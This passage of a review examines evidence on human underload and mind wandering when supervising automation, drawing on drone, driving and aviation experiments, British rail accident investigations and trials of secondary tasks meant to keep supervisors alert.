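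Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian did find the effect in their own first experiment, reported in *Influence of automation on mind wandering frequency in sustained attention* (2018). Seventeen people guided a simulated drone around obstacles for 45 minutes on one day and supervised an autopilot doing the same job on another. The drone had to avoid an obstacle about every 45 seconds. People clicked to choose a direction in the manual session and to acknowledge the autopilot's choice in the automated one, so the two sessions required about the same physical activity. The autopilot made one error, about three quarters of the way through.

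People reported unrelated thoughts at 49% of probes on average. Daydreaming was significantly more common in the second half of the autopilot session than in the first, but did not change significantly over time in the manual session. People also rated the automated session as less work. This study gives better evidence that automation increases daydreaming than the pilot studies do, because the experimenters decided who used the automation and when. The difference emerged only after about 20 minutes, which may be why Casner and Schooler's shorter sessions did not show it.

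If complacency caused the increase, people should daydream less when the autopilot often makes mistakes. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested this in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*. Sixteen people supervised an autopilot for 50 minutes on each of two days. It chose the wrong direction for 40% of obstacle clusters on one day and for 7% on the other. People trusted the more reliable autopilot more (3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.9), but they reported unrelated thoughts about equally often with both. Daydreaming increased on both days, from 30% of probes in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten.

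This result counts against a simple link between trust and daydreaming. It is weaker evidence about very reliable automation, because even the better autopilot made a mistake about every ten minutes. Participants also rated the two days as similarly demanding (1.9 and 1.7 out of 5), so the experiment barely tested the effect of demand.

Körber and colleagues found a similar increase over time in a simulated car. In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* (2015), 20 people supervised partially automated driving on a motorway for 42.5 minutes. They reported more mind wandering near the end than after the first five minutes, and their blinking and pupil size changed in ways that suggested fatigue. Yet their reactions on a detection task did not slow significantly. The task may have been too easy, or may itself have kept the drivers alert. The study had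 no manual drive for comparison, so the increase could have come from a long, dull session rather than automation.

### Cause, effect or symptom

The simplest explanation is that low demand frees the mind to wander, and wandering then causes misses. The first drone experiment supports the first step, since automation lowered workload and increased daydreaming in the same people. But the autopilot also made the decisions, leaving people only to click to acknowledge them. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that people in this role may feel less in control, lose motivation and turn to more interesting thoughts.

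The 2015 study of pilots offers some evidence that motivation matters separately from demand. When the aircraft was on its highest level of automation, both pilots were mostly watching it. The flying pilots reported unrelated thoughts at 21% of probes, and the monitoring pilots at 41%. The monitoring pilots were slightly less busy, talking or operating equipment at 22% of probes, compared with 30% for the flying pilots. Judging by how much less pilots daydreamed when they were busy, this difference would explain only about three points of the 20-point gap. Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots feel less involved when they are told to monitor.

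As evidence for the second step, Gouraud and colleagues cite a simulator study by Yanko and Spalek in which drivers reacted more slowly to unexpected events when their minds wandered. However, Head and Helton argued in 2016 that the link could also run the other way, because people may report that their minds had wandered after realising they had performed badly. In a reading experiment, they found no significant link between mind wandering and awareness of what was on the screen. Gouraud and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by scheduling probes independently of events and by giving people a separate answer option for thoughts about their own performance. Neither drone experiment was designed to test whether mind wandering led to missed errors.

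Falling motivation could produce both daydreams and misses without either causing the other. A bored supervisor may think about dinner and also stop bothering to check the gauges. Researchers could test this by varying demand and motivation separately, giving some people an easy task and others a harder one, and paying half of each group for every failure they catch. If payment reduced both daydreaming and misses while demand stayed the same, motivation would be at least part of the cause. This would still not show that the daydreams themselves caused misses. To test that, researchers would need to introduce the same failure when people are daydreaming and when they are not, which requires a way to recognise a daydream without asking about it.

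### When wandering does little harm

Some daydreaming seems to happen during gaps in the work. Pilots in the 2015 study reported it at about 43% of probes when no altitude call was pending and 30% when one was. Casner and Schooler regard this as circumstantial evidence that pilots were often aware of their daydreams and had some control over them. They point out that 84% of the daydreams during approaches came between calls. But 74% of all probes during approaches also came between calls, so the pilots' timing was only slightly better than chance.

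How much harm a daydream does may depend on whether the supervisor is aware of it. *Thoughts in flight* cites research on people reading *War and Peace*, who often failed to notice that their minds had drifted from the text. Supervisors can choose a quiet moment for a short mental break only if they take it deliberately. The article also cites evidence that brief breaks can help people stay vigilant, and that mind wandering can help them solve problems and plan their lives. These benefits do not necessarily make a supervisor better at catching failures.

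The drone supervisors caught about nine in ten of the autopilot's errors in both conditions of the reliability experiment, even though they often daydreamed. But an orange circle warned them of each approaching collision. Daydreaming would probably do more harm where a failure produces no warning.

*The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. Even if this is right, supervisors do not always need perfect attention. One of the best drone operators that Cummings and colleagues studied was often distracted but kept checking back.

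### Detecting wandering from the eyes and brain

Software could detect mind wandering without interrupting people, but early attempts were not very accurate. In their 2017 review, Gouraud and colleagues report scores between 0.22 and 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If someone's mind wandered half the time and the software flagged half of all moments, a score of 0.33 would mean it was right about two times in three. Most of these attempts involved people reading, not supervising machines.

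Eye measurements are also inconsistent. In both drone experiments, people's pupils were smaller when their minds wandered, by less than 0.2 mm on average, but some other studies found larger pupils. People also blinked more during mind wandering in the reliability experiment, but not significantly more in the other one. Passive fatigue can produce similar blink patterns, but heart rate might help to distinguish it from mind wandering. McWilliams and Ward cite studies that linked mind wandering to a faster heart rate, whereas heart rate has tended to be slower during automated driving. They caution that this difference needs replication.

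Brain recordings give more direct evidence that daydreaming weakens people's response to their surroundings. In *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2021) had 18 people supervise the drone while responding to occasional beeps, and analysed recordings from 15 of them. When people reported unrelated thoughts, the beeps produced a weaker early brain response, and alpha waves were stronger towards the back of the head. A person whose mind is wandering may therefore take in less from alarms as well as displays. But these differences were averages over many moments, and detecting a single daydream as it happens is harder.

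Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the road*, used two EEG systems, one a new mobile design, to compare 28 people during manual and partially automated simulated driving. They examined alpha, beta and theta waves as signs of vigilance, not of mind wandering specifically. A device for cars would need to tell whether fatigue or daydreaming caused low vigilance, because a tired driver may need to stop, while a daydreaming one may only need a reminder to watch the road.

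## Aviation and rail incidents attributed to underload

Accident investigations examine serious failures, which field studies of supervisors rarely record. Some of the most explicit official findings about underload come from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates accidents on Britain's railways and tramways. RAIB states a cause without qualification if it is satisfied with the evidence, calls it "probable" if it is highly likely, and calls it "possible" if there is some evidence but a good deal of doubt. RAIB considers underload a probable cause of a fatal tram accident in Croydon, but only a possible factor in a death at Stratford station.

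### The Croydon tram

At 06:07 on 9 November 2016, a tram carrying 69 passengers came out of a tunnel in Croydon, south London, in darkness and heavy rain. It entered a sharp curve at 73 km/h, where the limit was 20 km/h, and overturned. Seven people died and 19 suffered serious injuries. *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (RAIB, 2017) includes the driver's last actions, which the tram's data recorder logged.

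| What the driver did | Distance to the speed-limit sign | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed his usual braking point without braking | 340 m | 79 km/h |
| Braked for less than a second | 185 m | 79 km/h |
| Braked again | 57 m | 78 km/h |
| Entered the curve | 0 m | 73 km/h |

The tram would have overturned at any speed above 49 km/h. When the driver braked for the second time, even full normal braking would almost certainly have been too late, although the emergency brake might have prevented the accident.

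The tram had little automation. The driver controlled it by hand, though RAIB thinks cruise control was probably holding the speed from about the tunnel entrance. RAIB found no relevant fault in the tram, so the accident is evidence about low demand rather than about supervising automation. If underload caused it, Young's suggestion that underload may occur only with automation looks doubtful, unless cruise control was enough automation to produce it.

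The driver needed to do very little for about 49 seconds before his usual braking point, longer than anywhere else on the network. RAIB concluded that underload probably caused him to lose awareness of driving. Such a loss is much faster than passive fatigue, which researchers have studied in simulated drives of ten minutes or more. Its timing is closer to Young and Stanton's finding that attentional capacity falls within the first minute of low demand.

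Lack of sleep is the main rival explanation. The driver started work at 04:53 and said he usually slept five and a half to six hours before such a shift. He may have slept less that night, because someone, presumably the driver, downloaded a work document to his phone at about 23:00, and the alarm went off at 03:20. RAIB thought it possible that he had built up a sleep debt and briefly fell asleep in the tunnel. The two explanations are hard to separate because, according to RAIB, underload can bring on a brief sleep even in a rested person and make one more likely in a tired person.

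The tunnel was also confusing. The driver usually braked at the second of two short gaps in the tunnel, which looked alike and were hard to see at night. He told police that he became disoriented and thought he was travelling in the opposite direction. Nine days earlier, another driver had mistaken his position in the same tunnel and taken the curve at more than 45 km/h. RAIB sent a questionnaire to all 146 drivers on the network, and 21 of the 59 who replied said they had missed their usual braking point there. Nine of them had used the emergency brake to slow down in time. The accident was therefore an extreme case of a common mistake, but the survey cannot show how often underload was responsible, because a fully alert driver can also miss an unmarked spot in a dark tunnel.

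The driver had taken the curve at least 693 times since the start of 2015, and his workload must have been similar on most of those trips. Low demand may have made a lapse more likely every time, but it does not explain why he had one that morning. Lack of sleep might explain it, because sleep varies from day to day, and so might cruise control, because he normally let the tram coast through the tunnel. RAIB suspected a brief sleep partly because it could find no other reason for him to lose awareness in conditions he had managed for about eight years.

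These explanations do not excuse the companies involved. Neither the tram operator nor Transport for London, which maintained the track, had recognised that a speeding tram might overturn on a curve. ORR's *Sandilands tram incident* records that a court fined them a total of £14 million in 2023 after both pleaded guilty to safety offences. RAIB published its findings before it had received a June 2017 audit of the operator's fatigue management, which it added in an update (RAIB, 2018).

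### A trapped bag on the Central line

On 31 January 2018, a 78-year-old woman was trying to board a Central line train at Notting Hill Gate on the London Underground when the doors closed on her bag. The train dragged her about 75 metres along the platform and another 15 metres into the tunnel, and she spent about a month in hospital. RAIB ruled out fatigue as a factor in the accident.

A train operator at Notting Hill Gate station did not notice a trapped passenger until the train was moving. The train drove itself between stations, while he opened and closed the doors, checked the platform on a screen in the cab, and pressed two buttons to start the train. According to RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Notting Hill Gate station, 31 January 2018* (2018), he had probably stopped consciously processing what was on the screen because his job combined a relatively low workload with the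 same few actions at every station.

RAIB based this partly on the timing of his button presses. Throughout the journey, he pressed the start buttons 8 to 10 seconds after pressing the button to close the doors. That left him 5 to 7 seconds to check the screen, which showed five camera images at Notting Hill Gate. Research on mainline trains recommended 10.5 seconds for four images. He also tried twice on this journey to start the train before it was ready, which other operators did about once in 1,100 departures.

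These records are better evidence than a driver's memory of his own state of mind, but they are also consistent with a driver skimping on checking the screen because he was in a hurry. The operator told investigators that he was conscious of keeping the service on time, and his stop at Notting Hill Gate was the shortest of the 16 that RAIB sampled, at 23 seconds compared with an average of 32. RAIB's reconstruction suggests that he would have had a clear view of the woman seven seconds before the train left, but that other people may have blocked it just before departure.

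The operator also relied on a light that came on when the doors had closed. The sensors could miss anything thinner than about 6 mm, and the trapped part of the bag was about 3 mm thick. Afterwards, he could not understand why the light had come on with something caught in the doors. This resembles complacency, but his trust in the light was understandable because the training handbooks implied that the train could move only when it was safe, and RAIB found that few staff knew otherwise. Accidents of this kind were rare, with about two every three years on the whole network, so an operator could do thousands of hasty checks without learning that they were inadequate.

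The Central line operator responded unusually quickly, whereas Saxby and colleagues' students braked late after watching automation. RAIB cites research in which low workload and repetition made people respond faster but less accurately, so the accident may still fit underload. But if underload can explain both slow and hasty responses, almost any response time would be consistent with it.

### Four trains at Stratford

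On the afternoon of 26 December 2023, Brian Mitchell, 72, fell from a platform at Stratford station in east London. His blood alcohol was more than three times the drink-driving limit, and he could not climb back up. About five and a half minutes later, a Jubilee line train hit him. Three more trains arrived over the next 26 minutes. All four were running automatically, each with an operator in the cab who was supposed to watch the track. RAIB's *Fatal accident at Stratford London Underground station* (2025) describes what each operator noticed.

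| Arriving train | What the operator noticed |
|---|---|
| First | A colleague and a bag on the platform, but not the man |
| Second | Two people on the platform, but not the man |
| Third | Something on the track that looked like an inflatable doll |
| Fourth | A body on the track, but the operator froze and the train stopped at its usual place |

RAIB tested how visible he would have been by putting a dark object on the track and running a train towards it. The test operator first saw the object from about 112 metres away, and could have stopped in time by braking at least 40 metres before it. However, the test operator knew to expect something on the track.

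RAIB gave two possible reasons why the first operator did not notice the man on the track. Automatic operation may have reduced the operator's attention, or the colleague on the platform may have drawn it away. The colleague was looking into the man's bag, and the operator remembered the colleague, the bag and an otherwise empty platform. This suggests that the operator was attending to the platform rather than the track, which fits distraction better than a general loss of attention. Automation could still have contributed, because an operator who does not have to stop the train has less reason to look at the track.

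Some operators also got ready to leave at the end of the journey. When RAIB inspectors watched 34 trains arrive at Stratford in January 2024, two operators were putting on coats, one was putting on a backpack, and another was standing at the cab door, away from the controls. A month later, the inspectors saw nobody putting on coats or bags there or at another terminus, perhaps because operators had heard about the investigation. None of the operators in the accident said they had been preparing to leave, but the observations are still valuable because they include ordinary arrivals, which accident reports usually leave out.

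Later accounts of the accident made the role of automation sound more certain. RAIB called it a "possible" underlying factor. The coroner's *Brian Mitchell* (Irvine, 2025) listed it as a likely contributory factor and added that at least three operators had failed either to notice the man or to override the automation. The Department for Transport's reply to the coroner (2026) shortened this to three operators who "failed to notice him". According to RAIB, two operators did not see him, one mistook him for a doll and one saw him. In Transport for London's reply, *Inquest touching the death of Brian Mitchell* (2026), the commissioner correctly pointed out that RAIB had said only "possible", though the company had an interest in making this point.

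London Underground assumes in its risk model that operators see a person on the Jubilee line track 58% of the time. If this is roughly right, operators miss people often enough that investigators can explain a miss without assuming the operator was in an unusual state of mind.

Operators also miss people when they drive manually. At Ickenham station in March 2025, a manually driven train struck a passenger who had fallen onto the track about two minutes earlier. RAIB's *Fatal accident at Ickenham London Underground station* (2026) suggests that the operator may have been concentrating on the platform and on stopping in the right place, just short of a red signal. It was dark, and in a reconstruction, an operator who expected an object on the track first saw it from 67 metres away. After a death at Waterloo in 2020, RAIB found that the operator of a manually driven train had missed a person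 on the track while focusing on the platform and the stopping point.

At Stratford, RAIB argued that manual driving makes operators look at the track, but at Ickenham and Waterloo the work of stopping the train seems to have drawn the operators' attention away from it. Operators may therefore miss someone because they have too little or too much to do, and these accidents cannot show which is more common.

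### Northwest Airlines flight 188

On 21 October 2009, an Airbus A320 from San Diego to Minneapolis flew past its destination. The crew were cruising at 37,000 feet when air traffic control told them to change radio frequency. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the first officer read back the correct new frequency, but the crew never made contact on it. They were out of touch for 77 minutes and had flown about 150 miles too far when they regained contact, according to MPR News' *NTSB to release material from Northwest jet overflight* (2009).

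As usual in cruise, the pilots were mostly supervising automation. They were also using their laptops to work on crew schedules, against company policy. They told investigators that they had not fallen asleep. The aviation news outlet AIN (2009) reported that both heard talk on the radio but did not follow it, and that neither noticed messages from the airline's dispatchers. FlightSource Aviation News' *NTSB Says Northwest Pilots’ Distraction Led to Overflight of Minneapolis* (2010) reproduces the official finding that a conversation unrelated to flying the aircraft had distracted them. The NTSB also found shortcomings in air traffic control.

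Distraction alone could explain the missed calls. In Casner and Schooler's simulator study, pilots missed most of the altitude calls that came due while they were talking or operating equipment. The Northwest pilots were mentally occupied with something other than the flight. Fatigue seems less likely. The Star Tribune's *NTSB* reported that they had spent 19 hours in San Diego before the flight, although a long layover does not guarantee good sleep.

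Low demand could still plausibly have led to the distraction by giving the pilots room for another task, which then took over their attention. Pilots are unlikely to get out their laptops during a difficult approach, and supervisors with time to spare often find other things to do, as Balfe and colleagues' rail signallers did. But low demand alone does not explain the incident, because most crews on equally undemanding flights land at the right airport.

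This incident counts as underload if the term is defined to include any case in which people perform badly because a task leaves them free to do something else. It is not evidence for Young and Stanton's theory, because the pilots could have had their full attentional capacity and used it on the schedules. They missed radio calls and the point at which they should have begun their descent, but not an automation failure, since no one has suggested that the aircraft malfunctioned.

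The cause of a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, is similarly ambiguous. Young attributes the crash to underload because the safety driver had so little to do, but the driver was reportedly watching a television programme on a phone.

### An inspector with a theory

Young presents the Croydon, Central line and Uber accidents as examples of underload. He co-authored malleable attentional resources theory and was an inspector at RAIB from 2012 to June 2023, during which time RAIB investigated both rail accidents. His experience may have helped him recognise a problem that other investigators would have missed. But because he worked there, RAIB's findings are not fully independent evidence for his theory, whether or not he took part in these two investigations.

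Young's influence is easiest to see in the Stratford investigation, which RAIB completed after he had left. RAIB cites a 2002 article by Young and Stanton to support its claim that attention degrades when workload is low. If Young then cited Stratford as an example of underload, the reasoning would be circular, because RAIB had used his theory to interpret the accident. But RAIB did not rely on his work alone. In the Central line investigation, it drew on research about train drivers and consulted two University of Warwick academics about why people fail to see things in plain view.

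Young's short summaries also leave out most of the rival explanations. He does not mention the tram driver's sleep, the features of the tunnel, or the Central line operator's trust in the door light, all of which RAIB considered seriously.

RAIB also has a practical reason to pursue causes it cannot prove, because its purpose is to prevent future accidents. After Stratford, it recommended that London Underground review how underload may affect the operators of automatic trains, as it had already done after two other accidents. A 30% chance that underload contributed to an accident may justify a precaution, but a recommendation made on that basis adds little to the evidence that underload did contribute.

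### The trips nobody counts

Accident reports trace the causes of trips that ended badly, so they leave out nearly all the quiet trips on which nothing went wrong. Without those trips for comparison, nobody can tell whether low demand makes accidents more likely. If nine in ten trains on a line arrived under automatic control and automation had no effect on attention, nine in ten missed hazards would still happen on automatic trains. Operators on the Jubilee line normally drive by hand only at weekends, so a series of accidents under automatic operation would not be surprising even if automation were harmless.

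Successful monitoring rarely prompts an investigation. In September 2024, a train at Clapham South struck a passenger whom its operator had not seen on the track. The operator of the next train saw the passenger and reported the sighting. RAIB mentions that sighting only because the first operator had missed the same person.

Investigators also have to infer mental states after the event. The Croydon driver could not remember braking in the tunnel, and RAIB cautioned that his account of being disoriented might be his "best attempt at explaining his actions, rather than a true memory". The Northwest pilots had a professional interest in how investigators understood their behaviour, and regulators soon revoked their licences. Investigators can use a job's tasks and data recorders to establish that it was undemanding, but not whether the person's attention had shrunk, wandered or gone to something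 else.

Better records of near misses would help researchers compare how often operators notice a person on the track in automatic and manual driving. London Underground recorded 100 falls from platforms between June 2021 and May 2024, 13 of them on the Jubilee line, where trains struck five of the people who fell. These figures do not show how often an operator saw someone in time, or whether the train was running automatically. In December 2025, Transport for London began testing software at three Central line stations that uses camera images to detect people on the track. In principle, such a system could record every fall and make the comparison possible. But if falls were spread evenly over the network's 272 stations, the three trial stations together would have only about one every three years.

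Falls are also so rare that it is hard to tell whether anything has improved. Transport for London finished retraining its 3,500 existing train operators in December 2025, partly to make them watch the track more closely as they enter stations. Its assessors have since found that operators do watch the track, but the company says it cannot quantify how much the training has reduced the risk.

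## Trials of adding moderate activity to keep supervisors alert

London Underground trained its operators to watch the track more closely. Another approach is to give supervisors slightly more to do. Underload theories of vigilance imply that a small extra task will help, whereas overload theories imply that it will do harm, so trials of secondary tasks can test the theories as well as the remedy. These trials have found both benefits and harm, but many of the benefits were steadier driving rather than better detection of failures.

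### Questions during an automated drive

Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but demanding*, tested the idea in simulated partially automated driving. The 117 participants, whose average age was about 20, watched a 45-minute video of a drive in a car that controlled itself. An oncoming car passed every two seconds, and 68 of the 1,350 cars crossed the centre line. Participants had five seconds to report each hazard by pressing the space bar.

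One group did nothing else. The other two also answered eight recorded yes-or-no questions, which came at unpredictable times, about one every five and a half minutes. One of these groups got general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. The other got questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 mph, and had to look for the answer on the right-hand side. No question coincided with a hazard.

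The results fit neither underload nor overload theories. Underload theories predicted that the road questions would help more than the general-knowledge ones because they are more engaging. Overload theories predicted that the road questions would do more harm because they use the same sense as the main task.

| Questions | Hazards detected | Average misses out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 3.7 |
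| General knowledge | 98.0% | 1.4 |
| About the road | 94.5% | 3.7 |

People who answered general-knowledge questions missed over 60% fewer hazards than people who only watched. Their detection rate fell between the first and second quarters of the drive and then held steady, while in the other two groups it kept falling until the third quarter. Responses still slowed in all three groups, from an average of 1.03 seconds in the first quarter to 1.11 seconds in the last.

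Mishler and Chen think that the road questions made people more engaged but also competed with the search for hazards, because both tasks needed vision, and that these two effects cancelled out. General-knowledge questions needed only hearing and a little thought. Their explanation is plausible, since someone looking for a speed limit sign on the right is not watching the oncoming lane on the left. But eight quick glances in 45 minutes would take very little viewing time, and none came during a hazard. To cancel a benefit that lasted for minutes, the questions would probably have had to change where people looked between questions, for example by making them check every sign in case they were asked about it. Eye tracking could test this.

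Another explanation is that the general-knowledge questions worked as short breaks. Mishler and Chen suggest that a question may interrupt unrelated thoughts and let people return to the task refreshed. Unlike a question about a road sign, a question about January takes the mind off the road for a moment. If the benefit came from these breaks, it would not show that people had needed more to do, since they already had to judge a car every two seconds.

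The high detection rates also limit the finding. In the first quarter, people caught 98.7% of hazards, which left almost no room for a secondary task to improve detection. The whole benefit was about two extra hazards caught per person. In the third quarter, detection rates averaged 93.4% but varied widely, so a few people who missed many hazards probably pulled the average down. With about 39 people in each group, having a few more such people in one group than another could explain part of the difference. A hazard also appeared every 40 seconds on average, far more often than in real supervision.

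Mishler and Chen conclude that both depletion and disengagement cause the vigilance decrement. They base this partly on signal detection measures. People became less sensitive and also less willing to respond, which they take as a sign of disengagement. But as in the foggy-road experiment, false alarms were so rare (about 2% to 3%) that the apparent loss of sensitivity may not be real. The questionnaires also provide little support for the conclusion, because all three groups became less engaged and more distressed, and neither these changes nor the workload ratings differed significantly between groups.

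### Talking to tired drivers

Earlier trials mostly involved people who were steering for themselves. In *Effects of rest and secondary task on simulated truck-driving task performance* (Drory, 1985), 60 truck drivers from a mining company operated a simulator for seven hours. Some also did a spoken task, which Mishler and Chen describe as a brief exchange every 15 minutes. These drivers performed better than the others but felt more tired. An extra half-hour of rest made drivers feel less tired but did not improve their performance. If the drivers had been short of attentional resources, their performance should have improved with the extra rest and not with the spoken task.

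Games can also help keep drivers alert, at least while they last. Gershon and colleagues (2009) had ten people drive a simulator twice, for 140 minutes each time. In one session, a trivia game began after an hour. The drivers became more alert and drove better, but the effect on arousal, though immediate, was short-lived. This is hard to reconcile with Mishler and Chen's 2023 experiment, in which a question every five and a half minutes seemed to help with hazards that appeared well after the answer. Perhaps expecting another question kept people attentive between questions.

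In 2011 Atchley and Chan found that drivers kept to their lane better when they did a word task at the end of a short, monotonous drive. Atchley, Chan and Gregersen (2014), in *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*, extended the drive to 90 minutes and analysed data from 40 students. A recorded voice gave a new word every four seconds, and the driver replied with whatever word came to mind. One group did this only for about the last ten minutes. When they started, the variation in their lane position fell from 0.51 to 0.38 metres, and EEG recordings suggested that they had become more alert. In the same period, the variation was 0.55 metres among drivers with no secondary task and 0.46 metres among those who listened to a radio show.

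A fourth group did the word task from the start and showed no benefit by the end, when their lane position varied by 0.49 metres. Atchley and colleagues take this as evidence that continuous talking removes the benefit. But after the first ten minutes, this "continuous" group did the task for only two minutes in every ten. The task may have stopped helping because it was no longer new, rather than because the group did too much of it.

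The continuous group also recalled only 34% of the billboards along the road, compared with 64% for drivers with no task. Drivers who started talking late recalled 64% as well, but they had passed most of the billboards before they began, so their score is not evidence that talking leaves recall unaffected.

Steady lane keeping is also doubtful evidence of alertness. At the start of the drive, before anyone was tired, the drivers who were talking already kept their lane better than those with no task, although the EEG recordings did not suggest that they were more alert. Atchley and colleagues acknowledge that distracted drivers may notice fewer small deviations and so make fewer corrections. They think the improvement late in the drive was real because the EEG changed at the same time. Even so, a supervisor whose car does the steering needs to notice failures, which lane keeping cannot measure.

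Two smaller studies measured safety more directly. In *Potential Benefits of a Concurrent Verbal Task When Feeling Fatigued*, Chan and Atchley had 12 people listen to short stories and retell them while driving. Near the end of a 90-minute drive, they followed the car ahead about four metres more closely when they had done this throughout than when they did it only in the last ten minutes. In an earlier experiment, *Effects of Cell Phone Conversations on Driver Performance*, Chan and Atchley had a parked car suddenly pull out in front of 30 students as they drove. Students who were talking did not differ significantly from those who were not in how well they avoided it, but with ten in each group, only a large difference would have shown up.

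### A digital companion

In *Stimulating Conversation*, Large, Burnett and colleagues tested whether talking to a digital assistant could keep lone drivers alert. A professional actor in a nearby room played the assistant, speaking in a slightly computerised voice while a colleague looked up facts for him. He offered to set reminders, warned of congestion and chatted about whatever the driver raised. Twenty people drove on a dull simulated motorway for half an hour with the assistant and half an hour without it, in the early afternoon, when people tend to be sleepy.

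Drivers felt more aroused after talking to the assistant and kept their lane better. When a pedestrian walked out from behind a vehicle parked on the hard shoulder, they lifted their foot from the accelerator an average of 170 metres before reaching the pedestrian, whereas without the assistant they did so only after driving past.

This difference is striking, and it concerns a hazard instead of steering. But the pedestrian appeared only in each person's second drive, so the comparison is between two groups of about ten people. The actor also pretended to lose the signal shortly before the hazard so that nobody would be talking when it appeared. This was a sensible way to test whether the benefit outlasted the conversation, but the sudden silence may itself have made drivers look up, and the experiment could not show how drivers respond to a hazard while talking.

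The drivers were also steering and controlling their speed. In a car that does both, an engaging conversation might become the driver's main activity. Mishler and Chen cite a 2015 study by Miller and colleagues in which people in an automated car were less likely to become drowsy if they read or watched videos than if they only supervised. The participants had 20 seconds' notice before they had to take over. Someone absorbed in a film may be wide awake and still miss a failure that comes without warning. Drivers also get interruptions that aren't designed to keep them alert, such as the push notifications studied in *Examining Driver Vigilance in Partially Automated Vehicles* (2025).

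### When extra work does harm

Extra work can also make monitoring worse. In experiments from 2011 and 2013, Helton and Russell had people hold information in memory while they watched for rare signals. Performance declined more steeply with the extra load, whether people were remembering words or positions. Remembering positions hurt performance further when the signals also depended on position.

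A later study, *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015), tested what people should do during a break. In the larger of its two experiments, 521 students watched a small oval flash every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key if it was slightly further from the centre than usual. After about three and a half minutes, most switched to something else for nearly two minutes, then returned to the ovals. The table gives the students' sensitivity just before and after this interval, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

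| Activity during the interruption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rest | 0.860 | 0.913 |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 |
| Watching for a letter O | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| Remembering the positions of dots | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Watching the ovals as before | 0.874 | 0.831 |

Only the improvement after rest and the decline without a break were statistically significant. But of the 120 possible orders of the conditions, the observed one was among the two that Helton and Russell had derived from resource theory. The more an activity had in common with watching the ovals, the less people recovered. Boredom does not easily explain why watching a countdown helped more than doing a new task.

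The results fit the idea that general-knowledge questions help because they don't require vision, but they don't explain why people who answered such questions while still watching the road did better than people with no questions. The oval task was also very intense, with a decision every 1.2 seconds and a signal in almost one of every five. People probably need a rest after a few minutes of that, whereas a supervisor who has seen nothing happen for hours may not need one.

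Neither of two kinds of extra activity helped in a task closer to real surveillance. In *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011), 16 civilian and military staff at a US Air Force base watched two simulated video feeds of street junctions for suspicious behaviour, which occurred about once every two and a half minutes. In one of two 45-minute sessions, each person was also interrupted at random times, either by an alarm or by a task that involved putting spoken digits in order. Workload ratings averaged only 34 out of 100 without the interruptions, so extra activity should have helped if low demand was the problem. However, only about eight people tried each kind of interruption, and each session had only about 18 targets.

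French and colleagues had hoped to reproduce an experiment by St. John and Risser (2007), in which similar interruptions reduced misses by about 30%. Those interruptions came whenever a person missed a target, and French and colleagues suspect that this timing explains why the results differed. The interruptions may also have served as feedback that the person had just missed something, which would explain why a simple alarm worked as well as the digit tasks.

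This method is of no use for real failures, because a system that detected that the supervisor had missed one could raise an ordinary alarm instead. It would work only with planted test errors or with sensors that detect inattention. Carretta and French (2012) report that St. John and Risser's digit task was more effective when physiological signs of inattention triggered it. Carretta and French's own study did not use such triggers and found no evidence that the task helped.

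### What separates help from harm

Mishler and Chen point out that the helpful tasks tend to be brief and occasional, while the harmful ones tend to run continuously, load memory and overlap with the monitoring. Because these features usually occur together, comparing studies cannot show which of them matters. The harmful tasks also came mostly from laboratory experiments with frequent signals, and the helpful ones from long, dull drives, so the difference may lie partly in how busy people already were.

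The evidence on memory load is mixed. Holding letters or positions in mind made people worse at detecting signals, but retelling stories, which also takes memory, steadied tired drivers' steering in the last ten minutes. Detection and steering may respond differently to the same secondary task. A better comparison would use one monitoring task and vary the secondary task's memory load and frequency separately.

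Timing could matter as much as the type of task. Mishler and Chen never asked a question during a hazard, but real failures can occur at any moment. If each question and answer took ten seconds, eight questions would take up 80 seconds, or 3% of the drive. If people missed every hazard that appeared in that time, the extra misses would cancel most of the 3.4-point benefit. People would probably catch some of those hazards, but St. John and Risser found that their digit tasks interfered with detection when a target was in view. A task that ran for half the drive would need a far larger benefit to be worthwhile.

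It is less clear whether the secondary task should be related to the main one. Young advises that it should, especially in safety-critical work, and gives the example of a driver who describes the road aloud. The 2023 experiment seems to contradict this, because irrelevant questions helped and questions about the road did not. Young also recommends returning control to the person from time to time.

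However, a task can concern driving without directing attention to the likely failure. The road questions made people look at signs, while the hazards were in the oncoming lane. In a simulated air traffic control study by Pop and colleagues (2012), people clicked on each aircraft as it entered the airspace, so the secondary task made them look at what they were monitoring. It prevented the vigilance decrement, but only after extended practice. A running commentary might work similarly if drivers described what other vehicles were doing, but it would also keep them talking. Young suggests such commentary without citing a trial. Researchers could test his advice by repeating the 2023 experiment with questions about the oncoming cars.

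When failures can take any form, it may be impossible to design a task that directs supervisors' attention to where a failure will appear, but a short irrelevant question at least does not draw their eyes to the wrong place.

### Task pre-loading

Adding activity all the time may be unnecessary if a system can predict when the person will be needed. Young, Birrell and Davidssen (2011), in *Task pre-loading*, proposed adaptive systems based on malleable attentional resources theory. These systems would raise demand before that point, so that the person's reduced attentional capacity had time to recover.

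A car that will hand back control at a motorway exit could start giving the driver small tasks two minutes beforehand, such as confirming the lane or the distance to the vehicle ahead. This method could suit planned handovers, because the exit's location is known in advance. It would not have helped the driver in Culver City, because Autopilot did not predict that it would fail to stop for the fire truck. If the automation could predict such failures, it could usually warn the driver or slow down.

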